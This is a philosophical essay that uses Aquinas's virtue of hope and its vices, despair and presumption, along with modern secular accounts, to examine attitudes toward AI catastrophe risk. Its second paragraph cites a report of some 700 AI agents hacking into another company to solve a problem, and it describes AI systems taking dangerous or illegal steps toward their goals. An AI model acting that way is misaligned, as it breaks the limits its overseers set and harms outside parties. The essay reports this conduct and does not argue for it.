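# Hope as a virtue between despair and presumption, applied to AI risk

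## Hope, despair and presumption in Aquinas

Hope is an ordinary emotion, but Christian thinkers have also long counted it among the virtues, the stable dispositions that let a person feel, judge and act well in some area of life. The most systematic account is in the *Summa Theologiae* of Thomas Aquinas (about 1225 to 1274), an Italian friar and philosopher. He identified two vices opposed to hope, despair and presumption. A person who despairs turns away from a hard but possible good as if it were out of reach. A presumptuous person counts on a good while ignoring what getting it requires. This account bears on how someone who takes the risk of AI catastrophe seriously should face the future.

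AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by advanced artificial intelligence. In the usual account of how it might happen, people hand more and more tasks to AI systems that act on their own, and a system may take dangerous or illegal steps towards the goal it was given. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) cites some 700 AI agents at OpenAI that hacked into another company this summer to solve a problem. Estimates of the danger vary enormously. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10% and the mean 18.3%, though only about a tenth of the people invited replied. The Forecasting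 Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a different event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist), but cautions that people mean different things by "doom". All these figures are credences, the probabilities that people assign to a claim, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

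People with the same credence can take different attitudes towards the future. Two researchers may both say 10%, yet one works on the problem while the other has stopped reading about it. Aquinas is useful here because he distinguishes the judgment about what is possible from the movement of the appetite that follows it, and discusses at length how the two can diverge.

### The object of hope

Aquinas defines hope by its object, the thing a person hopes for. He sets four conditions on that object in *Question 40. The irascible passions, and first, of hope and despair* (New Advent's English text of the *Summa*), and each condition distinguishes hope from a related state.

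- **Good.** People hope for what they take to be good. Fear regards an evil.
- **Future.** Someone who already has the good feels joy.
- **Arduous.** Nobody speaks of hoping for a trifle that they could have at any time. Where a future good is easy to get, plain desire is enough.
- **Possible.** Nobody hopes for what they cannot get at all. Someone who wants a hard thing and judges it unobtainable despairs of it.

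Applying Aquinas's account to AI is an inference, but the fit is fairly close. The good hoped for is a future in which people survive the arrival of advanced AI and keep control of it. That future has not arrived, and most people who worry about AI risk think it is difficult to secure. The condition in dispute is whether it is possible. The same person can fear the catastrophe and hope to avoid it, so fear alone does not show that someone has lost hope.

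Aquinas holds that we hope only for things that are difficult to get. He divides the emotions between two powers. The concupiscible power responds to things simply as good or bad, and desire belongs to it. The irascible power responds to them as hard to get or hard to escape, and hope belongs to it. A person must therefore want something before they can hope for it, but hope adds a readiness to meet an obstacle. Aquinas considers the objection that hope makes people feel secure and hence negligent. He replies that a sense of security breeds negligence only so far as it weakens the idea of difficulty, which weakens the hope as well. On that view, someone who regards a safe outcome with AI as the default, with nothing in the way, has a pleasant expectation but very little hope.

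Aquinas uses "possible" to mean possible for some power. His example is a dog that sees a hare. If the hare is too far off, the dog does not move; if it is near, the dog runs, "as being in hopes of catching it". The hare counts as possible only if this dog could catch it from where it stands. Aquinas adds that a thing can be possible for a human being through their own power or through someone else's, and that a person who relies on another's help attends to the helper as well as to the good. Very few people could do much about AI catastrophe alone, so nearly everyone who hopes for a good outcome is also hoping in others, such as safety researchers, company boards, legislators or the voters who choose them. One can then ask whether those people are able and willing to help.

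Aquinas describes hope as a "stretching forth" of the appetite, the part of a person that moves towards or away from things. This movement follows a judgment that a good is future, hard to attain and possible. Despair is a movement away from the same good. A person in despair still wants the good but recoils from it "by reason of its being esteemed impossible to get". Someone who has never cared what happens with AI therefore lacks hope without despairing.

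Hope follows what a person thinks possible, so it can go wrong when that judgment is wrong. Aquinas says that strength and wealth cause hope by making more things possible. Experience causes it too, because practice makes a person more able and can show that something is easier than it looked. But experience can also show that something once thought possible is not, so inexperience is a cause of hope as well. The young hope readily because they have met few obstacles, and drunk people because they are in high spirits and heedless of dangers and of their own shortcomings. Aquinas adds that all foolish and thoughtless people "attempt everything and are full of hope". Hope of this kind is not evidence of the hoper's chances, and a hopeful feeling about the future of AI can likewise have a good source or a poor one.

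Aquinas still thinks hope helps people act. They pay attention because they think the good they hope for is difficult to attain, and they keep up their effort because they think it is possible. Hope also gives pleasure, and people do more of what pleases them. He argues this from the nature of the emotion and supports it with scripture, but offers no observations that would test it.

### Passion and virtue

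The hope discussed so far is a passion, roughly what English speakers now call an emotion. Aquinas also writes of hope as a theological virtue, and the shared name makes the two easy to confuse. Miner (2009), in *Hope and despair*, stresses that the question with the dog and the drunkards deals only with the passions; Aquinas discusses the virtue of hope and the sin of despair later in the *Summa*.

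The passion of hope and the virtue of hope differ in their object, in where they reside and in where they come from. Aquinas explains in *Of The Subject Of Hope* that the passion responds to hard goods that a person can perceive or imagine through the senses, while the virtue responds to a good that only the intellect can grasp. That good is eternal happiness with God. The virtue is a settled habit of the will, while the passion comes and goes. People can't acquire the virtue by practice, because it is a gift of God's grace.

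In New Advent's *Question 17. Hope, considered in itself*, Aquinas argues that hope is a virtue. A thing is good when it meets its proper measure, as a good coat is neither too long nor too short, and human acts have two measures, reason and God. A person who hopes for eternal happiness relies on God's help to get it, so the act of hoping reaches God and is therefore good. Hope placed in a human being as the first source of happiness does not meet this measure, though Aquinas allows people to hope in one another as secondary helpers.

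For Aquinas, moral virtues such as courage lie in a mean, a fitting response that a person can exceed or fall short of. Hope in God has no such mean, because nobody can trust God's help too much. But Aquinas says people can err either way about the particular things they trust to obtain, when someone "presumes above his capability, or despairs of things of which he is capable". This clause comes nearest to the case of AI, where the good is earthly and the helpers are human. He also recognises a separate moral virtue, magnanimity, by which a person aims at great things within their own power. It is disputed whether these ideas amount to a virtue of hope without God.

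### Two vices and the false judgment behind them

Despair, as a vice, means turning away from a hard but possible good as if it were impossible. Presumption is a disordered hope in which a person counts on a good but disregards what it takes to get it, by overrating either their own power or the help they will receive.

Aquinas argues that despair and presumption both follow a false judgment. His principle in *The Summa Theologica* (1947), the English Dominican translation, is that a movement of the appetite is good or bad depending on whether the judgment it agrees with is true or false. He holds that God saves people and pardons sinners who repent, but a person in despair is moved as though God refused them. In the question titled *Presumption*, he argues that it is just as false to think that God forgives people who persist in sin, or gives glory to people who give up good works, and the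 presumptuous person hopes as though this were true.

Withdrawing from a good is therefore no fault when the good really is out of reach. Aquinas says that a physician who despairs of healing some patient commits no sin, and neither does a person who despairs of ever becoming rich. If a safe outcome with AI were beyond anyone's power, giving up on it would resemble the physician's case and would not be a vice on Aquinas's terms.

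Aquinas holds that a person can despair without losing their faith. Such a person still believes the general truth that the Church can forgive sins, but a habit or an emotion has corrupted their judgment of their own case, so they think that *for me, in the state I am in, there is no pardon*. The distinction carries over naturally to AI, though this is again an inference. Someone may hold a defensible general view, that the danger is large and that laws and research can reduce it, and still be moved by the thought that there is nothing left for a person like them to do in this decade. Changing their estimate of the risk would not solve the problem, because their mistake is about what they themselves can do.

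Aquinas describes presumption as immoderate hope, but he denies that the presumptuous person trusts God too much. Such a person hopes for something that does not befit God, such as forgiveness without repentance, and in doing so thinks less of God's power. The fault lies in expecting the good without its conditions. Following Augustine, Aquinas notes that some vices deceptively resemble the virtue they oppose, as cunning resembles prudence, and that presumption resembles hope in this way. The presumptuous person relies on the same helper as the hopeful one and sounds much like them, so a listener who wants to tell them apart has to ask what each thinks must happen first.

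Aquinas thinks that faith supplies a standard of truth, so he can say with confidence which judgments are false. Nobody has such a standard for AI, and this is the weak point in applying his account to it. LeCun's credence of under 0.01% and Yampolskiy's of 99.9% cannot both fit the evidence well, yet neither man can refute the other by pointing to a settled fact. A number alone is therefore weak grounds for accusing someone of despair or presumption. The accusation is easier to support when it addresses the more specific claims that people attach to their numbers, such as that no possible policy could change the outcome, or that somebody competent is bound to fix the problem in time, because those claims are often open to argument.

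### The modern account and its trouble with despair

Recent philosophers have tried to define hope with fewer conditions. On what they call the standard account, a person hopes for an outcome if they desire it and give it a probability between 0 and 1. Milona's *Finding Hope* traces this account back to Hobbes and others. Milona does not hope to ride a magical dragon across the galaxy, because he thinks it impossible, and he does not hope that the sun will rise tomorrow, because he thinks it certain. J. P. Day's 1969 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), asks only for "some degree of probability, however small".

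This definition requires less than Aquinas's. It more or less keeps his condition that the object of hope be good, by requiring that it be desired. It doesn't require that the object be difficult to get, and some of its defenders don't require that it be in the future either, since people say they hope that a friend did not suffer before he died. It keeps possibility, but as a numerical probability, whereas Aquinas treated it as a relation between a good and someone's power to get it.

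In *The nature of hope* (2009), Ariel Meirav argues that the account mistakes cases of despair for cases of hope. His example, which Milona reproduces, is a man who comes home delighted with a lottery ticket. His wife would like the money just as much and agrees that the chance of winning is one in a hundred thousand, but he hopes to win and she does not. Since they share the same desire and credence, hope must contain something more.

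In Meirav's example, the wife has a look of "amused indifference", which is an odd picture of despair and nothing like the recoil that Aquinas describes. She may not care to dwell on the ticket. But the argument still holds, because it needs only one person who satisfies both conditions without hoping. The two researchers who both say 10% are a higher-stakes example of the same point, provided that they want a good outcome equally.

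Meirav distinguishes hope from despair by how a person sees some outside factor, such as nature, fate or a god. The hoper sees it as working in their favour, while the despairing person sees it as hostile or indifferent. Milona raises several problems for this view. A man who knows about his boss's illegal dealings may hope that he will find the courage to report them next week, although he regards the matter as entirely up to him. Someone can also hope that a thoroughly corrupt political system will somehow produce a decent result, without imagining that it is on their side. And, as Adrienne Martin argues, a person looking for a job may see family and public programmes as helping and still despair.

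Milona's repair keeps the two conditions, desire for an outcome and belief that it is possible, and adds that the belief must directly shape the desire. He imagines a diner, Cynthia, who wants a slice of pie and takes for granted that she will order one. Then she hears that the kitchen often runs out at this hour. She now hopes for pie, so she tries to catch the waiter before the other tables can. In despair, the belief and the desire are both present but disconnected. A sports fan concedes that her team has a chance but believes that it will lose. She acts on the second belief, and may not even watch the game.

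This comes close to Aquinas's penitent, who accepts the general truth about forgiveness but is moved by a gloomier estimate of his own case. Milona's version suits cases like AI better because the despairing person need not believe that the good is strictly impossible. They can sincerely put its probability at 40% and still live as though it were zero. Milona says that he offers no full theory of despair and does not explain, for example, why it feels so bad.

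### Hope and optimism

In everyday talk, hope and optimism mean nearly the same thing, but the difference matters for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that optimism is a desire for an outcome together with the belief that it is more likely than not, or more likely than the evidence leads others to think. Hope needs no such belief. A dying patient's family can hope for a cure they do not expect. Philosophers disagree about whether a hope must meet some threshold of probability to be *rational*. Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale think it must, but almost no philosophers set a minimum probability for hope itself.

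Aquinas's account separates how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is from whether they hope, despair or presume, two questions that public argument tends to merge. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% is a pessimist by ordinary standards, but they can still hope, since they leave a 20% chance of a good that they want and may be working towards. Someone who puts it at 5% is an optimist, but they may not hope in Aquinas's sense, because they may see no difficulty in reaching that good. Whether they presume depends on why they expect things to go well. They may have studied the safeguards closely, or they may just be used to things turning out fine.

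## Can hope be a virtue without God?

Aquinas would answer no. The hope he counts as a virtue is hope in God, so a person who hopes well for a cure, or for people to keep control of advanced AI, does not have that virtue merely by doing so. In *Discovering the Virtue of Hope*, Milona quotes a blunter version from Josef Pieper, a twentieth-century Catholic philosopher, for whom hope "is either a theological virtue or not a virtue at all". Several secular philosophers now think hope can be a virtue without God, though they disagree about what that virtue would be.

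### The case against ordinary hope

Aquinas treats ordinary hope as a passion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on his definitions no passion is a virtue. Fear, like hope, is a passion, and people praise the courage that regulates it rather than the fear itself.

People can also misuse ordinary hope, which can run to excess like any other passion. In *Of Hope, Considered In Itself*, Aquinas considers the objection that hope therefore isn't a virtue, since Augustine held that "no man makes ill use of a virtue". Aquinas's reply defends only hope that relies on God. But he adds that nobody can misuse a moral virtue that meets the standard of reason, which leaves room in principle for a virtue that makes ordinary hope reasonable.

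He thinks we already have one, namely magnanimity. In *Of Magnanimity* he describes it as a "stretching forth of the mind to great things". The word now suggests generosity towards a beaten rival, but Aquinas, following Aristotle, means the disposition of someone who attempts great deeds and judges correctly that they are equal to them. The link with hope runs through honour. Great honour is a hard good, and hard goods are what people hope for, so the virtue that governs the pursuit of great honour also governs hope. (The magnanimous person cares about doing what deserves honour and thinks little of the applause.)

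Magnanimity does much of what a virtue of hope should do. It keeps the mind firm in pursuing a hard good, as fortitude, Aquinas's name for courage, does in mortal danger. It helps to banish despair. It also restrains people, because the magnanimous person's aims do not exceed their worth. Aquinas reserves its acts for great people, but he thinks that a virtuous person of modest standing can have the disposition and would act on it if their position allowed. If he is right, someone who hopes well for earthly things is magnanimous and does not need a separate virtue of hope for them.

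Bobier (2018), in *Why Hope is not a Moral Virtue*, sides with Aquinas against what he calls a growing consensus. He opposes the view that the virtuously hopeful person feels the right amount of hope for the right things. Milona sets out two of his arguments. One is that a moral virtue governs a recognisable area of life. Courage governs fear and confidence in dangerous situations, and temperance governs the desire for bodily pleasures, especially food and sex. But people hope for very different things, such as a successful grant application, a friend remembering their birthday or world peace, and it is hard to see what single area these belong to.

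The other argument is that hope can go wrong in two separate ways. A person can misjudge what is possible or how likely it is, and can desire the wrong things or desire things to the wrong degree. Someone can judge well but desire badly, or the reverse. Bobier concludes that hoping well involves two dispositions and that "the virtue of hope" is a misleading name for the pair.

Michelle Marvin, who reviews the debate, finds that the two sides start from different ideas of what makes something a virtue. Luc Bovens and Adam Kadlac call hope a virtue because it promotes human well-being, whereas Bobier and Barbro Fröding rely on traditional definitions of virtue. The traditional approach supplies two useful tests. If nobody can misuse a virtue, then a bad person should not be able to have virtuous hope in full. An army officer planning a coup, for example, wants something difficult that he may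 well get, so he certainly hopes, but an account that calls his hope virtuous is mistaken.

The second test is redundancy. Milona says that before we posit a new virtue, we ought to ask whether a familiar one already fills its role. The obvious candidates are courage and practical wisdom, which is the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation. For anyone who accepts Aquinas's list of virtues, magnanimity is also a candidate.

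### Hope that does good and hope that judges well

Kadlac, in *The Virtue of Hope* (2015), argues that hope is a virtue in so far as it gives people a more realistic view of the future than optimism or pessimism does, promotes courage and encourages solidarity with others. He counts only deep and lasting hopes, so a passing fixation on the lottery would not qualify. Someone who hopes to work in a museum may go to graduate school and take out loans for it, while the hope that a restaurant serves beer is idle and barely affects what a person does. Kadlac replaces God's help with the company of people who share the hope. But he thinks hope produces this solidarity, and it gives the hoper no particular reason to expect success.

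Milona objects that Kadlac shows only that hope is valuable, not that it is a virtue. Aristotle had already noticed that hope supports courage by making people confident that they will overcome obstacles, but he still classed it as an emotion. A good night's sleep also supports courage without being a virtue. The coup plotter does well by Kadlac's measures too, since he may judge the garrison more realistically than the optimists and pessimists around him, and he is brave and loyal to his fellow conspirators. Kadlac has some room to exclude the plotter, because he allows that hope can fail to be a virtue and considers how it relates to our beliefs about what is good. It is harder for him to answer the objection that hope is redundant as a virtue, because if we admire hope for making people brave, we seem to be admiring their bravery.

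Kadlac could avoid confusing an emotion with a virtue by denying that hope is an emotion. Adrienne Martin's theory offers a way to do this. She treats hope as a "syndrome" of feelings, thoughts and motives. The hoper considers the odds good enough to permit planning and daydreaming, and sees their own desire as a reason to do both. Martin says such hope is a virtue when it helps someone overcome a trial or live well within its limits.

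Milona replies that people can hope fully without endorsing their hope. He borrows a case from Bovens, in which a spectator at a car race notices that they are hoping for a spectacular crash and is ashamed. The spectator keeps hoping, but does not believe that the hope is a reason to choose a seat with a good view. Similarly, people can fear flying while judging it safe. The comparison is persuasive, and if it holds, the virtue must be a trait that regulates hope.

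In *What's the use of hope?*, Setiya (2022) distinguishes hoping for an outcome from the trait of being hopeful, which he describes as "finding hope where hope ought to be found". Although he is not religious, he bases this on Aquinas's distinction between hope as a passion and hope as a virtue, and he follows Aristotle in placing the virtue between two opposed vices. One is inflating the odds or refusing to give up on very remote possibilities, and the other is playing down chances that may be worth taking. The person who hopes well is realistic about probabilities and holds possibilities open when they should. Setiya says that hope can hurt more than despair, but that its point is to preserve the chance of acting.

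Setiya's trait perfects a person's grip on what is possible. No particular helper takes God's place in his account, although he says that we don't hope for what is wholly up to us and urges people who worry about climate change to act together. A serious problem is that the trait looks redundant. He describes hoping well as a matter of truth, which means attending to what is possible, and a matter of will, which means having the courage to conceive alternatives. Practical wisdom and courage seem to cover both. This may not trouble him much, since he also writes that "it's the action, not the hope, that matters". The coup plotter may judge his odds accurately and keep his nerve, so Setiya can exclude him only by requiring, as Aristotle would, that people hope for the right objects. Setiya agrees that what we hope for is the question to ask, but he answers it with good examples and gives no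 general standard.

Han-Pile and Stern (2024), in *Is Hope a Secular Virtue?*, reply to the claims that hope is not good for the person who has it, that it does not stand between two vices, and that nobody can cultivate or exercise it. The suspicion that hope does people no good is at least as old as Plato, who wrote of "gullible hope" in the *Timaeus*. Han-Pile and Stern answer that gullibility belongs to unwarranted optimism, which a skilled hoper avoids. On their account, the two vices are unwarranted optimism and despair.

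The claim that hope can be cultivated is more awkward, because people cannot start hoping just by deciding to. Han-Pile and Stern propose that we have "aspirational" control over hope, which they call "medio-passive", a grammarians' term for verb forms between active and passive. Falling asleep may be a fair comparison, since a person can go to bed and turn off the light but then has to let sleep come. In *How to Educate Hope* (2023), Michael Lamb, who directs a programme on leadership and character at Wake Forest University, offers a little evidence that indirect effort works. One student in his class, a self-proclaimed pessimist, tried to make hope a habit and reported feeling more hopeful after keeping a gratitude journal.

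A review essay in the Dublin Review of Books uses two prisoners, Andy and Ben, to explain what the skilled hoper does differently. Both want to escape, and each puts his chances at one in three, but Andy sees a real possibility while Ben sees almost certain failure. On Han-Pile and Stern's view, and on Andrew Chignell's similar one, Andy hopes because he focuses on the reasons his chances are as high as one in three.

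Andy's hopeful focus does seem to add something to courage and practical wisdom, since Ben has the odds right and may be no more afraid than Andy. But a hopeful focus is not always better. If the guards shoot escapers, Ben may be wise to dwell on the two-in-three chance of failure. The story also leaves out why Andy is in prison. He could be a murderer with another victim in mind, and he would focus on his chances just as skilfully. And nobody else in the story takes the place of divine help, because the hope depends on how the hoper directs his own attention.

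In 2013 Nancy Snow proposed that hope is an intellectual virtue, an excellence in thinking and finding things out. Her proposal concerns the half of hope that Bobier assigns to accurate judgment. *Hope as an Intellectual and Civic Virtue of the Imagination* (2023) builds on her work and suggests that hope engages the imagination and so expands the range of what is possible. Once a person has educated their hope, it strengthens the intellectual virtues of the imagination and disposes them to trust themselves and other people. This is partly plausible, since an engineer who cannot imagine any way of making a system safe is unlikely to search for one. In 2018 Snow added a civic version of the virtue, an entrenched "openness to the political possibilities a democratic government can provide". On these accounts, trust in oneself, other people and democratic government replaces God's help.

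Aaron Cobb criticised the 2013 proposal in his 2015 paper *Hope as an Intellectual Virtue?*, and his doubt seems fair. An intellectual virtue ought to bring people closer to the truth, and hope does not reliably do that. It may keep a researcher at a problem until she solves it, or keep her for years at a problem that has no solution. If educated hope means hope that respects the evidence, it is usually called good judgment. Bad people can also have intellectual excellences, such as the imagination needed to plan a coup. Milona suspects that courage accounts for much of the civic version of the virtue. Citizens need to stand up to extreme movements that threaten their democracy, and hope is a useful psychological tool for doing so.

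Any of these accounts can exclude the officer by requiring good ends and good judgment. Aquinas requires both for all the virtues, since he holds that prudence, his name for practical wisdom, connects them. But the more good judgment an account of hope requires, the harder it is to distinguish hope from practical wisdom.

Milona has a convincing answer to the second half of the dilemma. A person may do brave things by habit without understanding why they are right, and practical wisdom supplies that understanding, but nobody concludes from this that courage is redundant. Practical wisdom completes every moral virtue, so its presence in hope is no objection, provided that hope has its own subject matter, as courage is concerned with danger.

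### Priorities and helpers

Milona looks for that subject matter in the everyday idea of having your priorities straight. He first considers narrower virtues, such as a parental virtue, which a parent would lack if they ardently hoped their child would become a professional athlete when the child loves reading and writing. He hesitates because every context in which people can hope well would then need its own virtue, making the list endless. He wants a more general virtue that includes good parental and political hopes.

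His example is Vincent, a literature professor who is also a father and a keen painter. Vincent is working late on a paper on the opening night of his son's school play. He hasn't promised to go, and his son would understand if he stayed away. Both his choice and his reason for it show something about his priorities, since he might go to support his son or only to avoid an argument with his spouse. On this view, people have their priorities straight when they direct their central hopes at the right ends, rank them properly and act on them. The strength of a hope lies in how much it influences a person's attention, motivation and feelings, and which reasons they recognise. If Vincent regularly sat with his son while worrying about work, his hopes would be in the wrong order even though he was there.

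This lets Milona answer both of Bobier's arguments. First, the virtue has a characteristic occasion, which is when someone decides what to do with their time. Second, Milona denies that hope must include a belief about the odds. A person who has often been lucky with the number eight may feel likely to win on a scratch card called "Lucky 8s" while believing that they will almost certainly lose. If hope can rest on a feeling of likelihood, people can train it by habit, as they train fear, and don't need a separate intellectual virtue.

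The priorities account passes both tests fairly well. It excludes the coup plotter because the virtue requires the right ends. Vincent isn't afraid of anything when he puts down his brush to mark student papers, so his virtue isn't courage. But the account loses much of what makes hope distinctive. Attending a school play is not a hard good in Aquinas's sense, and it involves very little uncertainty. The virtue looks more like well-ordered love, and Milona does find a precedent there. Augustine defined virtue as "rightly ordered love", and in *Between Presumption and Despair*, Lamb argues that Augustine also encouraged hope for temporal goods, as long as it was rightly ordered.

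Milona's account also lacks a substitute for divine help, and this gap matters more for AI. Someone may rank human survival far above their own career and still assume that competent people are dealing with the danger. Their priorities would be in order, but they would still be presuming, because presumption in Aquinas's sense concerns how a person expects to get the good. The priorities account mainly covers which goods a person pursues.

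In *How to Educate Hope*, Lamb remarks that people usually discuss what we hope for and forget whom we hope in, though for Aquinas the object of hope includes the helper as well as the good. *Aquinas and the Virtues of Hope* (Lamb 2016) applies this structure to politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes the democratic virtue as one that perfects acts of hoping in fellow citizens to achieve democratic goods. Fellow citizens replace God as the helper, and democratic goods replace eternal happiness. The opposed vices of presumption and despair also carry over, and the article opens with a historian's warning that unwarranted optimism and unwarranted pessimism are the "dual dangers" of democracy.

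Aquinas's text gives this project some support. He allows people to hope in one another as secondary helpers, and he notes in *Of Hope, Considered In Itself* that we blame some people because nobody can trust them to help. He also says that hope, strictly speaking, concerns one's own good, but that someone united with another by love can hope for the other's good as for their own. Democratic hopes need this extension because many of the goods hoped for will go to other people. So does the hope that people born a century from now will be safe from AI, which on these terms makes sense only for someone who cares about them.

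It is less clear that Lamb's civic hope is distinct from magnanimity. For Aquinas, magnanimity aims at difficult goods within a person's own power, while theological hope aims at a difficult good that people can get only with another's help. An earthly good that people can get only through one another seems to fall between the two, so civic hope could be a separate virtue that aims at such goods.

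In *Of Magnanimity*, Aquinas says that nobody is self-sufficient, and that a magnanimous person will have confidence in others to the extent that they need them. Magnanimity therefore covers some of our reliance on others, but only when we rely on them in the course of a great deed of our own. A citizen who votes, and once served on a jury, has attempted nothing great, and almost everything she hopes for politically will come from other people's efforts. Her hope can go well or badly, and courage doesn't settle which, since a brave and clear-headed official may still give up on colleagues who would have helped if asked. On balance, reliance on other people's efforts is the best candidate for a subject matter that belongs to hope.

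Lamb's substitution of fellow citizens for God has a drawback, because fellow citizens let people down. Di Ceglie (2025) emphasises in *Thomas Aquinas and the Certainty of Hope* that Aquinas saw certainty as characteristic of the virtue of hope. Hope in other people cannot be certain in that way, and anyone who claimed such certainty would be presuming on them. Reliance on people therefore needs limits that reliance on God did not. Lamb's partial remedy in *How to Educate Hope* is friendship, since friends can remind us of our limits when we are tempted to presume and support us when we are tempted to despair.

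In *A Commonwealth of Hope*, Lamb develops a civic hope from Augustine. Ogle (2023), reviewing the book, argues that if hope grows from faith, and civic faith means trusting one's fellow citizens, then civic hope depends on civic trust. So where citizens have good reason to distrust each other, appealing to hope will not create the missing trust. Ogle also doubts that Lamb can separate human goodness from the love of God and remain faithful to Augustine, who saw love of God and its opposite as fundamentally different postures towards reality. This is a difficulty for an interpreter of Augustine, but a secular reader who only wants to borrow the structure need not resolve it.

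The officer is an awkward case for Lamb too. He hopes in his fellow conspirators for a difficult good, and he may have excellent reasons to trust them. His hope fails to be a virtue because its end, a coup, is not a democratic good. Lamb can fairly exclude him on this ground, since Aquinas also defined the virtue of hope by its end. But it means that we can't call hoping in others a virtue without specifying what the hope is for.

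### What hope about AI would need

Lamb's account applies to AI better than the others because hope about AI is mostly hope in other people. Applying it to AI is an inference, and it requires people to be clear about what they hope for, whether it is possible, and whose help they rely on.

For hope to be a virtue, its object must be worthwhile, and "AI going well" is too vague to establish that. It could mean that people survive and keep control, or that a single company or government dominates everyone else. An officer planning to use advanced AI in a coup also hopes the technology will work. A person who hopes well can describe the good they hope for in enough detail for others to judge whether they should share that hope.

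The good must also be possible for someone to bring about. Setiya observes that climate change can be more or less severe, so people who can no longer hope to stop at 1.5°C of warming should hope to stop at 2°C. Extinction is all or nothing, but people can still hope to make it less likely. Someone who thinks that no one can remove the danger may still believe that a treaty or a better method of testing would cut the chance from 10% to 8%, and hope for that. The imagination that Snow's successors praise can help people think of ways to reach a safer outcome, but they need evidence about a particular treaty or test to know whether it would work.

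In *Of Magnanimity*, Aquinas gives a good rule for judging whom to rely on for help. He says that a man becomes confident of help by observing that another person is "friendly to him and powerful". A company that builds AI may have the power to delay a dangerous system but strong commercial reasons not to, while a safety researcher inside it may badly want the delay but have no authority to order it. To rely on either, a person needs a reason to think that the company will become willing to delay or that the researcher will gain the authority.

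One published essay, Margaret Hu's *Hope in the Age of AI* (2023), does apply hope to the threat of extinction from AI. It responds to a statement that May from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, calling for the world to treat the risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hu asks for a "working hope", in which professionals join their expertise to a moral responsibility for how they use it, and she expects lawyers and technologists to draft the necessary laws together. She acknowledges that the United States had faltered for a decade in making law for new technology, and looks instead to individual American states and the European Union, whose AI Act was still a proposal. Her main evidence that lawmakers can succeed is the drafting of the US Constitution, a very different task from regulating a technology that changes within months. A person who puts their hope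 in such laws today needs more recent reasons. They should be able to name the law, the body that enforces it, and a case in which that body made a company act against its wishes.

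## What too much and too little hope consist of

An essay in The Conversation by a scholar of democratic virtues describes presumption as the excess of hope and despair as its deficiency. This makes the two vices roughly opposite ends of one scale, so hoping well would mean raising or lowering one's hope to a moderate level. Aquinas's account is more complex, and later writers who keep the two vices have had to add to them.

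### The mean and the midpoint

Aquinas places moral virtue in a mean between feelings or actions that exceed the rule of reason and those that fall short of it. He adds that, measured against reason, virtue is itself an extreme, because conformity to the rule is at one end and excess and deficiency are both at the other.

Aquinas says that someone who vows poverty, giving up all their wealth, still hits the mean if they do it for the right end and in the right way. If they do it to be admired, the same act is excessive, and if they break the vow, they fall short. The amount given up is the same in the first two cases, so it can't be what makes one of them right.

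What counts as fitting also varies from person to person, except in justice, where a just person gives what is due, no more and no less. The other moral virtues deal with emotions, and Aquinas observes that people differ in how they relate to their emotions. On this view, two people can hope for the same thing to different degrees and both hope well.

Hope in God has no upper limit, so presumption is the fault of hoping for something that does not befit God, such as pardon without repentance. In *Presumption*, Aquinas contrasts this with a sinner who counts on forgiveness but plans to stop sinning and repent. That person is not presuming, and their sin is lighter for it. Both sinners expect the same pardon, perhaps with the same confidence, but only the second intends to do what it requires.

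No hope in God is excessive relative to his goodness, but Aquinas says that hope can still observe a mean "in relation to us". A person can hope for a good beyond what their own condition allows, which is presumption, or fail to hope for one that it does allow, which is despair. The same person could make both mistakes at once. For example, an unrepentant man might take heaven for granted and also wrongly believe that he could never change his ways.

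Hope in human beings does have an upper limit, because people's power and goodwill are finite. A person can expect too much of a regulator. But Aquinas's remark about what befits the helper still applies. Someone who expects a regulator with no power to inspect AI companies to catch a dangerous system is ignoring what regulators need to do their job, rather than showing great faith in them.

### Treating an open question as settled

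Josef Pieper, who held that hope is a theological virtue or no virtue at all, explained both vices by how people regard a fulfilment they do not yet have. Pieper (1997), in *Faith, Hope, Love*, which includes his study *On Hope*, describes the virtue as the power to wait patiently for a "not yet". *On Reason and Hope* (2023), an article about him, summarises his view that human beings are always on the way to this fulfilment. Hopeful people direct themselves towards it although it exceeds their grasp, people in despair reject the possibility of reaching it, and presumptuous people suppose too early that they already have it.

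On this reading, a person in despair lives as though failure had already happened, and a presumptuous person lives as though success had. This explains why very gloomy and very cheerful people can behave alike. Both treat the outcome as settled, so they see nothing left to do about it.

Pieper can treat despair as always premature because, in Christian teaching, nobody's salvation is settled while they are alive. But the chance of preventing an AI catastrophe could run out, as Setiya thinks the chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C has, and if someone said so afterwards, that judgment would not be premature. Anyone who borrows Pieper's idea without his theology therefore has to show from evidence that the outcome is not yet settled.

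A confident forecast is different from a closed mind. Someone who puts the chance of a good outcome at 5% still treats the question as open if they would notice and respond to a promising treaty or safety technique. Someone who puts it at 60% but would not bother to look for such developments has, in practice, treated the question as settled.

### Wishful and wilful hope

In *The Art of Good Hope* (2004), the philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that what matters is the kind of hope, not the amount. She is replying to Luc Bovens, who wrote that hope obeys Aristotle's doctrine of the mean, so people should hope neither too much nor too little. McGeer argues that hope is part of being a human agent, so nobody can sensibly choose to do without it. People can only hope well or badly, and she uses characters from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch* to describe two ways of hoping badly.

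Fred Vincy is McGeer's example of *wishful* hope. He is a young gentleman who owes £160 and persuades a friend, Caleb Garth, to guarantee the debt. Fred feels sure that a present from his uncle, a run of luck or some clever horse-dealing will cover it. None of them does, and Garth's wife and daughter lose their savings. Fred goes on waiting to inherit his uncle's property, and he falls into despair when the uncle dies and leaves it to others. McGeer says that wishful hopers form their hopes straight from desire and leave the work of fulfilling them to somebody else.

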